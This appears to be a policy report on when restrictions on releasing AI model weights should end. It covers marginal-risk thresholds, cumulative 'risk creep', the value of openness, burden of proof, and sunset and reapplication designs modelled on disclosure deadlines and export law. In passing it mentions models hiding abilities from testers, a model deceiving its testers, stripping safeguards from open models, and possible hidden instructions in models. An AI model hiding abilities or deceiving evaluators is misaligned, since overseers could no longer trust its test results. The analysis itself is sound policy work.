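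Meta's 2025 framework classed a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could each fall short of the critical level, because an attacker could use either one. Their developers could each cite the other's model as the alternative, even if the second model was only nearly finished when the first was published.

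Anthropic and Meta have issued newer versions of these documents, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and a process for approving updates. Companies can move their own thresholds quickly, so outsiders need to know why they moved them and whether they would have done so without commercial pressure.

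### Reasons to raise or lower a threshold

A review should separate changes in the model's measured risk from changes in the risk that society will accept. If a rival publishes an equally capable open model, the marginal risk of releasing the restricted model falls and may drop below an unchanged threshold. Raising the threshold as well would count the rival's release twice.

The table below applies to capability thresholds. It is an illustration that draws on the proposals above, not a summary of any existing rule.

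| Development | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders reach agreed milestones | Raise | The same attack does less damage |
| Independent attackers fail to remove a safeguard | Raise | Fewer people can reach the dangerous capability |
| Trials show that high scores give little practical help | Raise | The test overstated the danger |
| Fine-tuning becomes cheaper | Lower | More people can make a model dangerous |
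| New tools improve existing models | Lower | Old scores understate what a model can do |
| Testers find that models hide abilities | Lower | Earlier passes become less reliable |
| Attackers combine several models | Lower | Testing each model alone misses part of the risk |
| Defences lapse or lose funding | Lower | Society can absorb less harm |

How much a threshold changes should depend on the type of danger. Raman and colleagues suggest setting a firm limit earlier for biological and chemical weapons than for hacking, because defences against those weapons take longer to build. A threshold for hacking could then move every few months as maintainers repair systems, while one for biology might stay the same for years.

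A competitor's announcement of an equally capable model is a poor reason to move any threshold, at least until someone has tested that model.

### When small increases add up

Marginal-risk thresholds can let total risk build up through a series of small increases, a problem that may not be visible in any one decision. Suppose developers publish ten models in turn, and each increases the total risk by 5%. Each release looks marginal, but after the tenth, the total risk is about 63% higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

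Smaller steps make the problem harder to see. If developers published twenty models that each raised the risk by 2.5%, the total would rise by about 64%, although each release would pass an even stricter test. *Marginal Risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument and adds that the effect grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. Williams and colleagues also warn of this gradual growth and note that the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls it "risk creep".

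Imprecise tests add to the problem. If a test has a margin of error of 8%, a reviewer cannot distinguish a 5% increase in risk from no increase. If each of ten successive models increased the risk by 5%, every reviewer could honestly report no significant difference from the previous model, while the total risk grew by 63%.

The arithmetic holds only if defences do not improve. If better defences cut the risk by 3% between one release and the next, the total after ten releases is only about 20% higher than at the start. If they cut it by 5% each time, the total ends slightly lower than it began. The objection is therefore strongest where defences improve slowly, as in biology.

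One developer's restraint may also reduce the risk very little. A reply to *Marginal Risk is BS* gives a hypothetical example of three companies, each with an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first company to build one has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The overall chance of disaster is about 89%, and removing one company reduces it only to 86%. The essay's author accepted that the original calculation was too simple because it ignored such overlap between risks.

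One company might prevent little by stopping alone, but that is a reason for a common limit and doesn't make the total risk acceptable. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold every owner liable.

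A regulator could use a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on 1 January 2026, and allow a total increase in risk of up to 20% above it. If each new release raised risk by 5% over the one before, the third would pass at 15.8% above the baseline and the fourth would fail at 21.6%.

This remedy works less well when some developers ignore it. Once a foreign company has published a model that exceeds the 20% limit, refusing to release an equivalent one protects few people and denies others its benefits. The regulator could then use the marginal test to measure how much risk the release adds, and the fixed baseline to measure how far the total has risen. If the release exceeded only the fixed limit, it would usually be better to strengthen defences and seek an agreement with other governments, since refusing one more release would not reduce the total.

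A simpler safeguard is to stop developers from using their own earlier releases as a baseline. Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope to justify a new open-weight model by comparing it with the developer's last one. Under a stricter rule, a developer could compare its model only with other developers' published models that independent testers had modified in the same way and that run on similar hardware. Two companies could still take turns raising the accepted level of risk, so this rule would slow the increase without stopping it.

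*Marginal Risk is BS* also raises the possibility of capping how fast risk may grow, though its author had not seen anyone propose this. If all developers together could add 10% a year, two releases that each added 5% would compound to slightly more than the annual allowance. Developers would have a strong reason to release models early in the year, before rivals used the allowance. A regulator would have to divide the allowance among developers in advance, and would need much better measurements of risk than anyone has now.

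Requiring more evidence to raise a threshold than to lower it is more practical, because reviewers can correct a threshold they lowered by mistake but cannot undo a release that a mistakenly raised threshold allowed. One credible demonstration that modified models can do serious harm might be enough to lower a threshold. Raising it might require two independent teams to reach the same result and defenders to have met their milestones.

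Such a rule could also let false alarms lower thresholds over time. If each review has a 10% chance of producing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten reviews is about 65%. A second team should therefore promptly repeat any alarming test, and the reviewer should restore the old threshold if that team finds no cause for alarm.

Developers can more easily predict these changes if reviewers explain in advance what would cause them. Commey recommends a written memorandum for every release decision that states the period it covers, the groups it affects, each group's chance of access with and without release, and the evidence behind those estimates. It should also define what would reopen the decision. For a model withheld because of its hacking skills, that might be an independent test showing that a published model completes as many exploits on similar hardware.

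## The value of openness and the burden of proof

A reviewer who compares a model with a risk threshold considers only the harm its release might do. To judge whether a restriction is worth keeping, the reviewer also needs to know what people lose while it lasts. Because the evidence will often be inconclusive, someone has to decide in advance whether a model stays closed or becomes open when nobody can prove either case.

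### What people gain from the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can watch what happens inside it as it runs, and can alter one part to see how its answers change. A hosted service usually shows them only the answers. A developer can give some researchers deeper access without publishing the weights, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2*. But the developer then picks the researchers and can end their access, which is a problem if their findings embarrass the developer.

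*Position* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, that the law require frontier developers to publish small "analog" versions of their models after a set delay. The argument relies on evidence that findings from small models carry over to large ones, but some may not. Dombrowski and colleagues found that refusals conceal a greater amount of dangerous ability in larger models, which nobody could have learned from the small models alone.

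The open letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 claims that openness can make AI safer, because many people can examine a model and repair its weaknesses, as they do with open-source software. Mowshowitz objects that most of this reasoning fits software better than weights. A programmer can read a faulty line of code and correct it, but nobody can find a flaw by reading billions of numbers. Outsiders' findings about an open model may help developers build the next one, but they do little to make the copies people have already downloaded safer.

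For a hospital or a law firm, privacy may matter more than research. The AI Frontiers guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls a hosted provider's promises of confidentiality "parchment guarantees" because the customer has to trust the provider to keep them. People who run a model on their own equipment don't have to share their data with anyone, and they can work offline. Customers who rent the model from a hosting company lose both benefits.

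Published weights also let people adapt a model for uses its developer never considered. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions that Ben Affleck used open-weight models with his own data on a recent film. Counts of modified models give a rough idea of the scale. In August 2025 AI Frontiers counted 160,000 for Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 for Meta's Llama. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, gave 151,448 for Qwen and said this was 2.6 times Meta's total, which would put Meta at about 58,000.

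The two counts probably use different definitions, since so many models are unlikely to have vanished. A large count doesn't prove that people have made many useful adaptations. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions whose makers deliberately removed every safeguard.

### Competition and independence

When several companies can host the same model, they have to compete on price, which Gupta and colleagues expect to push prices towards the cost of computing. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at roughly a fifth of the cost. The model was still months behind on AISI's hacking tests, so the one-point gap can't apply to every task customers might want it for. Venzke (2024) warns in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* that competition between models may achieve little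 if other parts of the industry remain concentrated.

Some critics fear that cheap open models will take away the revenue that funds frontier research. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) attributes this view to the policy analyst Dean Ball and finds it inconsistent with his belief that the best models will remain far more valuable than the rest. But both beliefs can be true. Suppose a closed developer can charge a premium only until an open model catches up. If the lag falls from twelve months to three, the developer has a quarter of the time to earn back its costs, however valuable its lead is while it lasts.

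Customers of a hosted model depend on its developer for continued access, but people can keep running an open model if its developer withdraws it or changes the terms, as Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Washington pulled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The shutdown was temporary, but businesses that relied on the model could not run it in the meantime.

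A supplier's control over its model can also protect the public. In *AI #176 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes a dispute in February 2026 in which the US military wanted contract terms that would have undone Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government started removing Claude from its systems. If the military had been using downloaded weights, it would not have needed Anthropic's consent.

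Countries that download foreign weights no longer depend on a provider, but they also have to trust the developer. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 test by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same study, so open weights alone don't explain the difference. The Manhattan Institute paper also raises the concern that Chinese models may contain hidden instructions. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence that a state has planted any, but users cannot reliably rule it out.

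### How widely people use open models

Judging by downloads on Hugging Face, the market is large and China now leads it. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Gupta and colleagues. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports that Qwen models alone had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026. Neither figure measures the number of users.

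Data on actual requests come mainly from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of its traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% in the busiest weeks of 2025. By April 2026, models from Chinese developers handled over 45% of a week's traffic. Andreessen Horowitz describes the 30% as a share of "all AI usage", but OpenRouter's traffic doesn't include companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's users are also probably keener than most developers to find a cheaper model.

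People who send requests through OpenRouter use somebody else's servers, so the growth in these figures shows that they value price and choice, but not that they value privacy or offline use.

### What happens to the benefits as a model ages

A restricted model reviewed after two years will offer the public a different mix of benefits than it did at launch.

| Benefit | Partial substitute without published weights | Likely change with age |
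|---|---|---|
| Research on the model's internals | Vetted access, small analog models | Persists |
| Repeating old experiments | Developer keeps the old version running | Persists, and matters more once the host retires the model |
| Private and offline use | Confidentiality contracts | Grows as hardware gets cheaper, unless a better small model appears |
| Adaptation | Hosted fine-tuning | Shrinks for new projects, persists for systems already built on the model |
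| Lower prices | Competing closed models | Shrinks quickly |
| Independence from a supplier | Contracts with several suppliers | Persists as a fallback |

People disagree about how fast the commercial value shrinks. The July letter recommends that organisations save the most advanced models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised ones elsewhere. If they do, an old model could remain useful for years. Ball replies, in remarks Mowshowitz quotes, that people have called models good enough since GPT-4 and have been wrong each time. If Ball is right, an old model's weights are worth little to businesses, but the developer would also lose few sales by publishing them.

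Developers still seldom do it. Gupta and colleagues say that the leading laboratories withhold even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

An open model's research value lasts longer than its practical value because a scientist may need that particular model. Most programmers can switch to a newer open model if it writes better code, but a researcher who wants to know why a particular model deceived its testers cannot study a substitute. Researchers also keep using older open models when they are convenient. For example, Dombrowski and colleagues' 2025 study of the safety gap included a Llama model that Meta had published the year before. A reviewer could ask hosting sites for monthly downloads by model age to find out how common this is.

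Cheaper hardware adds less to the value of old models than one might expect. If rental prices halved every two years, the hardware to run Kimi K3, which now costs about $138,000 a month, would still cost about $35,000 a month after four years. By then, someone with a modest budget would probably prefer a newer, smaller model, because models small enough to run at home have recently matched frontier performance within about a year.

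The balance of benefits could change over time. Suppose a model's release would be worth 10 units a year at launch: 7 from commercial use, 2 from research and 1 from private use on people's own machines. If the commercial value halves every six months, research stays constant and private use doubles over two years, the total after two years is about 4.4, nine tenths of it from research and private use. An advocate of releasing the model at that point would have a stronger argument in the benefits to science than in those to competition.

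### Power in few hands

AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential technology from a handful of companies. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly compares free yeomen with corporate serfs. Even *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which opposes open weights at the frontier, concedes that restriction concentrates capability in fewer hands.

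Publishing weights spreads the use of a model much more widely than the ability to build the next one. Alexander observes that people who hold open weights can use the model but not improve on it as a frontier laboratory could. AI Frontiers accepts that few companies may be able to afford frontier training, and that some may later stop publishing their models. The public would then still depend on those companies for new models.

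This argument depends heavily on timing, because a company's power over its customers comes largely from its lead over what they can get elsewhere. Releasing a model three months after launch would reduce that lead, but releasing it after three years would probably have little effect on the company's position.

Mowshowitz argues that openness could reduce freedom. If anyone could run a model capable of mass destruction, governments might resort to intrusive surveillance to stop misuse, leaving people less free than if the developer had never published it. This argument depends on how dangerous open models become and whether governments would respond that way, and nobody has established either. It is still a reason to consider the likely political reaction when estimating a release's harm.

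### Release unless someone shows harm

The most permissive mainstream position is that developers may publish a model unless someone shows that the risk is unacceptable. AI Frontiers would require that evidence to meet a minimum level of confidence, and would restrict a model only if less burdensome measures would not work. The July letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The Cato Institute thinks government favouritism towards closed models currently threatens innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security.

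Supporters of open release can point out that an attacker needs more than a model. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists laboratory skill, materials and equipment among the obstacles to making weapons, and notes that foreign open models would remain available whatever the United States did. Uncertain rules also burden open developers more than closed ones, because only a closed developer can cut off a customer if a regulator objects.

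Part of the factual case is out of date. AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but a year later GLM-5.3 was building complete browser exploits. This affects the argument about weapons less, because hacking, unlike building a weapon, requires little beyond a computer.

Convincing evidence of harm may arrive only after publication, when nobody can recall the weights. Alexander is willing to accept this for most dangers. He expects governments to ignore warnings but react strongly to a first, smaller disaster, and he would rather save political effort for dangers where the first warning would come too late. He reasons that AI should double the effectiveness of a biological attack before it multiplies it a thousandfold, so a minor attack would probably come first.

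Alexander himself raises the best objection, that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast. Going from a twofold to a roughly thousandfold increase takes nine doublings. If each doubling took four months and attempts happened once every five years on average, the chance of no attempt during those three years would be about 55%. Alexander thinks AI would make attempts more frequent, which would improve the odds of an early warning. A ban after the first attack would still leave the model used in that attack in circulation.

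### Release after a test

Anthropic wants the evidence before a model's weights are published. In his July statement, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He thought banning American companies from using Chinese models would be pointless, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory tests, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities, as well as controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation.

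Critics suspect that the tests would amount to a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to prohibit everything that makes such models good. Alexander finds the "public good" statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Amodei answers that testing should determine whether a model is too risky. He has not said what result would be good enough, and a strict pass mark could in effect ban open models.

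Applying one test to open and closed models can also favor the closed ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that any reason for reviewing closed models applies to open ones too. But a fair test of an open release has to remove the safeguards, while a fair test of a hosted service can leave them on, so a hosted model may pass when an equally capable open one fails. The different results reflect a real difference in risk, but they also give companies that sell hosted access a commercial advantage.

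The two positions are closer than their supporters make them sound. AI Frontiers would accept compulsory outside evaluation and a written release decision "if necessary". The two sides still disagree about what should happen when the evaluators cannot tell whether the model is safe.

### Release on a schedule or at launch

Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose giving American laboratories an antitrust safe harbour if they publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The laboratories want this legal protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation without facing claims that they have formed a cartel. The three argue that American releases are now so irregular that other companies cannot plan around them.

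The protection is useful to the laboratories. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, competitors that agree to slow development together could face claims of illegally restricting output, and existing safe harbours cover them only partly. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the Biden administration withdrew US regulators' general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and that none has been in place since.

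The Manhattan Institute paper acknowledges that few models would be suitable. Each has to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the developer's best work. The benefits also depend on what counts as a "version", since a smaller model trained for the purpose could lower prices without helping researchers understand the restricted one. A failed evaluation would excuse a laboratory from publishing, so a laboratory that prefers to keep its model private has a reason to want it to fail. The evaluators would therefore have to be independent enough to notice if a developer exaggerated the danger.

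Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes a law under which any model that a company offers to the public must become open-weight the same day, with internal models exempt. Gold believes this would slow the frontier companies down. He believes complicated safety rules would instead protect them, because only large firms can afford the lawyers and every incident leads to another rule.

His law would be simpler than the alternatives, but he is too confident that nobody could dodge it. A company could do so by selling its best model privately to a hundred large customers or using it only internally, which would leave the public with less access than today. Developers would also lose the trial period that hosted access gives them. A company worried about a model could refuse to launch it, but could no longer offer it with safeguards that outsiders cannot remove.

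### No open weights at the frontier

*MAIAM*, by Chai K. Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, proposes publishing small educational models freely, applying graduated controls to stronger ones, and never making the weights of the top tier publicly downloadable. It rates each system on capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, and the highest single rating decides the tier. Its main argument is that testing the original model does not cover the modified copies other people will make. It cites an experiment in which researchers undid Llama 2's safety training for under $200.

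*MAIAM* is less helpful for deciding when a restriction should end. Its formula for the permitted breadth of access has no term for the date, rival open models or society's defences. A model could move to a lower tier if its developer supplied better evidence of safety or regulators changed the criteria. Otherwise it would stay in the top tier even after dozens of equally capable models had become public.

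Mowshowitz is blunter, writing that open frontier models are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this". He concedes that the level at which openness becomes dangerous is higher than he expected, and that supporting open models below it is reasonable. He thinks that when open models match Claude Mythos Preview, society will have to fix enough software flaws in time or suffer the consequences. His view could therefore allow some later releases if those fixes succeed.

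He also argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that it is bad for defenders and attackers to have the same model, though less bad than for attackers to have the better one. Defenders would prefer to be ahead, as they were with patches and exploits. That supports giving them a head start, but it doesn't show how long it should last.

### Who profits from each rule

The letter's signatories grew from 25 companies to more than 270 in two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Many would profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs them, and cloud companies rent out the servers. Palantir had announced a plan with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies. The Atlantic Council quotes a group of startups that warned the White House that losing foreign models would be a "tax on intelligence".

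Several signatories have interests on both sides. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI, which sells closed models, signed the letter within days. Signing required little of them, since the letter did not oblige anyone to publish a model. Google and OpenAI signed it but did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group Nvidia formed to share open security tools.

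Anthropic had published no open-weight model when it declined to sign, and all three of its proposals would benefit its business. Export controls and action against distillation would hold back rivals, and strict tests could delay cheaper competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep others out.

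Gold builds AI infrastructure and could expect cheaper models to build on if every commercial model became open. Cato and the Manhattan Institute are think tanks and Mowshowitz writes a newsletter, so they have less to gain from the sale of any particular model. Toh and Jain's foundation also promotes the safety framework that *MAIAM* builds on. These interests are a good reason to have someone else check a company's figures on rivals' safety, or an investor's figures on how many people use open models, though they don't determine who is right.

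### Disagreements about facts and about errors

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could measure whether wider access leads to more repairs than attacks, how long old models remain useful, and how much a model helps someone without a laboratory.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements, because a reviewer can make two mistakes. Withholding a safe model deprives its would-be users of the benefits, and publishing a dangerous one harms people who may never have used it. Suppose that a safe model would bring benefits worth B before the next review, and that a dangerous one would do net damage of L. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, publishing is better on average when

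p < B / (B + L)

With B at 10 and L at 90, a reviewer should publish if the probability of danger is below 10%. If L is 990, the limit falls to 1%. Two reviewers who both estimate the probability at 5% would reach opposite decisions if one set L at 90 and the other at 990. One may expect a worse disaster, which is partly a factual question. But they may also agree about the likely damage and differ over how much weight to give a small chance of many deaths against a near-certain loss to millions of users.

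The burden of proof decides the cases in which nobody can estimate p well. Placing it entirely on the critics of a release is unfair while the model is restricted, because outsiders can't test weights they don't have. It is also a problem if the developer bears the whole burden, because nobody can prove that a model will never be dangerous, and a company that earns money from hosted access may not want to try. Özcan and colleagues would base openness on demonstrated safety, which works only if somebody has a reason to demonstrate it. If release depends on the developer applying for it, the weights of an old model that its developer has lost interest in could stay private indefinitely, even after the danger has passed.

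## Sunset, renewal and reapplication rules

A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless someone renews it. Under a reapplication rule, the restriction stays in place until a developer who was refused permission to release a model applies again and makes a good enough case. No complete regime of either kind appears to exist for model weights, so the four designs below are illustrations. The best evidence about how they might work comes from other fields, such as software security, official secrecy and export control.

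| Design | When the clock starts | Who must prove what | If the reviewer does nothing | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | When defenders get the model | Nobody, unless someone claims an exemption | Restriction ends | Rushed release |
| Expiry unless renewed | At the last decision | The reviewer, that release would still add serious risk | Restriction ends | Rubber-stamped renewal, or release by oversight |
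| Standing restriction with a right to reapply | At refusal, to limit how soon the developer may try again | The developer, that the risk is now acceptable | Restriction continues | Endless delay, repeated applications |
| Release on milestones | When defenders get the model, with no end date | The developer or defenders, that protections are in place | Restriction continues | Endless delay if nobody pays for the work, or milestones that are too easy |

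Under all four, a developer may publish the weights once a restriction ends but doesn't have to, and a company that earns money from hosted access may choose not to.

### Automatic expiry

Security researchers have long used fixed deadlines for publishing dangerous information. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, tells the vendor about each flaw and publishes the details after a deadline, which its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* currently sets at 90 days. The team publishes on day 90 whether the vendor repaired the flaw early, on the last day or not at all.

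The disclosure period starts when the vendor receives the report, because that is when the vendor can begin work. A restriction on weights could likewise run from the day defenders get the model. If a developer announced a model in January and gave defenders access in April, a six-month restriction counted from the announcement would leave them only three months.

Before Project Zero had deadlines, its researchers let vendors choose the date, and many repairs took over six months. Project Zero (2019), in a page updated in July 2025, counted 1,927 flaws since February 2015. Vendors repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension, which the team granted only if the vendor committed to finishing by then. The team published the other 60 without a repair. It was judging its own policy and had no comparison group, so vendors might have become faster even without the deadlines.

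*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* presents a model in which a vendor left to itself typically releases a patch later than is best for society. A disclosure deadline corrects this by putting pressure on the company that can write the patch. A deadline for publishing weights would put pressure on hospitals and volunteer maintainers, who may not have the staff to work any faster. The AI developer, which has the money, might not mind if they were late.

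The comparison is weakest on irreversibility. Nobody can unpublish the details of a flaw either, but they lose most of their value to attackers once users install the patch. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws hardly helps attackers, because each is usually only one part of a working attack and the patch tends to follow soon after. A model's weights can be used to find many flaws, including flaws in programs not yet written, and no patch removes that ability. Project Zero's argument would apply to weights only if attackers could already download something equally capable.

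Another difference is that greater severity shortens the deadline for fixing software flaws but is a reason to wait longer before releasing model weights. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days to repair serious flaws that its models find and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The most dangerous flaws get the shortest period because they are already in people's systems, where an attacker may find them at any time. A regulator that applied the same rule to weights would release the most dangerous models first, even though a dangerous skill in unpublished weights does not reach the public until someone releases, steals or reproduces it.

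Official secrets are a closer match, since a government cannot make people forget what it has declassified. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which governs classified information in the US, historically valuable records lose their classification after 25 years whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agencies can exempt some information, including anything that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. An equivalent rule for AI could let most restrictions expire but exempt models that give real help with a pandemic pathogen.

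Governments can postpone even automatic deadlines. President Clinton's 1995 order set the first declassification deadline for 2000, and later orders moved it to the end of 2006 because agencies had so many records to check. The 25-year period is also far too long for AI. Open models have recently caught up with closed ones in months, so a restriction on today's weights would almost certainly protect nobody after 25 years.

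Some software companies, for commercial reasons, set a date when the restrictions on their code expire. Under the Business Source License, created by the database company MariaDB, anyone can read a program's code but may not use it commercially in ways the company forbids. On a "change date", no more than four years after that version first became public, the code switches to an ordinary open-source licence. The switch needs no action from the company, because people already have the code and only their legal rights change. Restricted weights have to be uploaded, so a developer could miss the date. The developer could deposit them with a trustee instructed to publish them, but the trustee would be another target for thieves.

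### Keeping the period up to date

A period that suits today's technology may soon be too long. From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero gave developers 90 days to fix a flaw and users up to 30 more to install the patch before it published the details. Silvanovich (*Policy and Disclosure*, 2026) explains that attackers with language models find flaws faster and can use a patch to work out almost immediately how to exploit the flaw it fixes. She therefore considers the extra 30 days of secrecy meaningless, and the team has dropped them. It plans to cut the 90 days to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

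Anthropic gives two reasons for its own change, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Models can now help write repairs, and a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. These reasons correspond roughly to the two rates in Commey's formula for a defender-first window: how fast defenders work and how fast adversaries find a substitute. If only the second rate has risen, a shorter window gives defenders less time without any gain in speed. At Commey's baseline rates, a 90-day window gives defenders a 42% chance of finishing first. To keep that chance with a 30-day window, they would have to finish in 53 days on average instead of 146.

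Critics doubt that defenders can speed up that much. ITPro quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". It also reports that the firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), vendors consulted by Project Zero feared that a sudden switch would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers while they were still improving their methods. Project Zero phased in the shorter deadlines, and Anthropic will let reports already in progress keep their old ones.

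Release rules could change in the same way, with notice and only for new restrictions. A public register of restricted models would also make missed review dates easier to notice. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would name the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting each flaw. The register could similarly list the developer, the type of danger and the next review date without explaining how to misuse the model.

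Exceptions are probably unavoidable, but Project Zero says it has made only five in 12 years and recorded each publicly. The exceptions included Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of processor flaws, for which the team allowed 216 days.

### Expiry unless renewed

If a restriction ends unless renewed, the reviewer has to show that release would still add serious risk. This rule suits cases where the danger is likely to fade, and it prevents a restriction from surviving only because nobody has reconsidered it.

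Renewal can become a formality, though. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than 45 years. Officials have a similar reason to renew restrictions on a model even when the evidence is thin, because everyone will know who let the restrictions lapse if the release causes harm, while an official who extends them may never learn that the model was safe.

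A reviewer may also miss the date. If that happens at 5% of renewals and a model comes up for renewal every six months, the chance that its restriction lapses by mistake at least once in three years is about 26%. In most areas of law, an official who noticed the mistake could reimpose the restriction, but doing so here would achieve very little once the developer had published the weights.

If a reviewer of weights missed a deadline, a second body could take over the case. The restriction could continue for 60 days in the meantime, and the first reviewer could have to explain publicly what went wrong. Similarly, Anthropic plans to contact an outside coordinator if a software maintainer has not answered within 15 days. To keep reviewers from approving renewals without scrutiny, each renewal could also require stronger evidence than the last. A fresh comparison with open models might be enough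 for the first renewal, while the second would need a new worst-case evaluation by a different team.

The criteria for renewing a permission matter as much as how often it is renewed. From the end of 1996, the US government let companies export encryption products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover the keys. It renewed this permission every six months for companies that were making progress, but few customers wanted key-recovery systems. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in under three days, using a machine that cost less than $250,000. By then, a company's progress on key recovery had little bearing on whether 56-bit products were dangerous to export or even safe to use.

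The government dropped the condition for 56-bit products later that year. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most non-government customers after a technical review. It relaxed the rules in steps, so it could watch what happened and refuse later sales. A model's developer can monitor use and refuse access only while the model is hosted. The rules on published source code are a better comparison for open weights, because code on the internet is just as hard to recall. From 2000, a programmer could generally publish encryption code after notifying the government.

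### A standing restriction with a right to reapply

Under this design, the model stays restricted until the developer shows that the risk has become acceptable. This is the safest default for an irreversible decision, but also the easiest to abuse by doing nothing, because an understaffed reviewer can leave an application unanswered for years. A deadline for answering, with the same transfer to a second body if the reviewer misses it, would make that harder.

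Developers can reapply until a reviewer approves a dangerous model by mistake. If such a model had a 10% chance of passing each review, and the reviews were independent, it would have a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. Reviewers can reduce this risk by keeping earlier proof of danger on the record, so that a developer has to answer it when reapplying.

Under US declassification law, anyone may ask an agency to review a particular classified document, but the agency need not review it again if it has done so in the past two years. Two years would be too long for AI models. A six-month wait between applications might work better, provided the developer could apply sooner if something important changed.

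Export law has treated the availability of an item abroad as a reason to lift controls on it. Under the US Export Administration Act of 1979, as later amended, companies could ask the government to find that an item had "foreign availability". They had to show that the countries concerned could get an item of comparable quality from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The president could keep the control on national security grounds but then had to negotiate with the supplying countries. If they were still supplying the item after six months, or 18 with an extension, the control ended.

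This procedure suits restricted models well because it requires evidence that a real substitute exists, gives the government time to deal with the supplier, and sets a final date. But since anyone can copy a model file, a reviewer would compare dangerous skills and hardware needs rather than the quantity available. Releasing a model because of a misjudged substitute would also be permanent, whereas the government could restore a control on future shipments of a machine.

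Governments don't always accept foreign availability as a reason to loosen export controls. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list in 1996, he ordered that the availability of similar foreign products not be considered in control decisions. He argued that exports could harm national security even if similar products were available abroad, and that debating the facts in public might reveal classified information. A reviewer of AI models could make the same claim about secrecy when assessing a rival model's hacking skills. Letting an independent panel see the classified evidence would at least give someone outside the agency a chance to reject that claim.

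Outsiders, as well as developers, may need the right to start a review. A hospital that wants to run an old model privately, or a scientist who wants to study it, has more reason to seek a review than a developer that has moved on to newer models. A successful review would allow the developer to publish the weights but wouldn't require it to.

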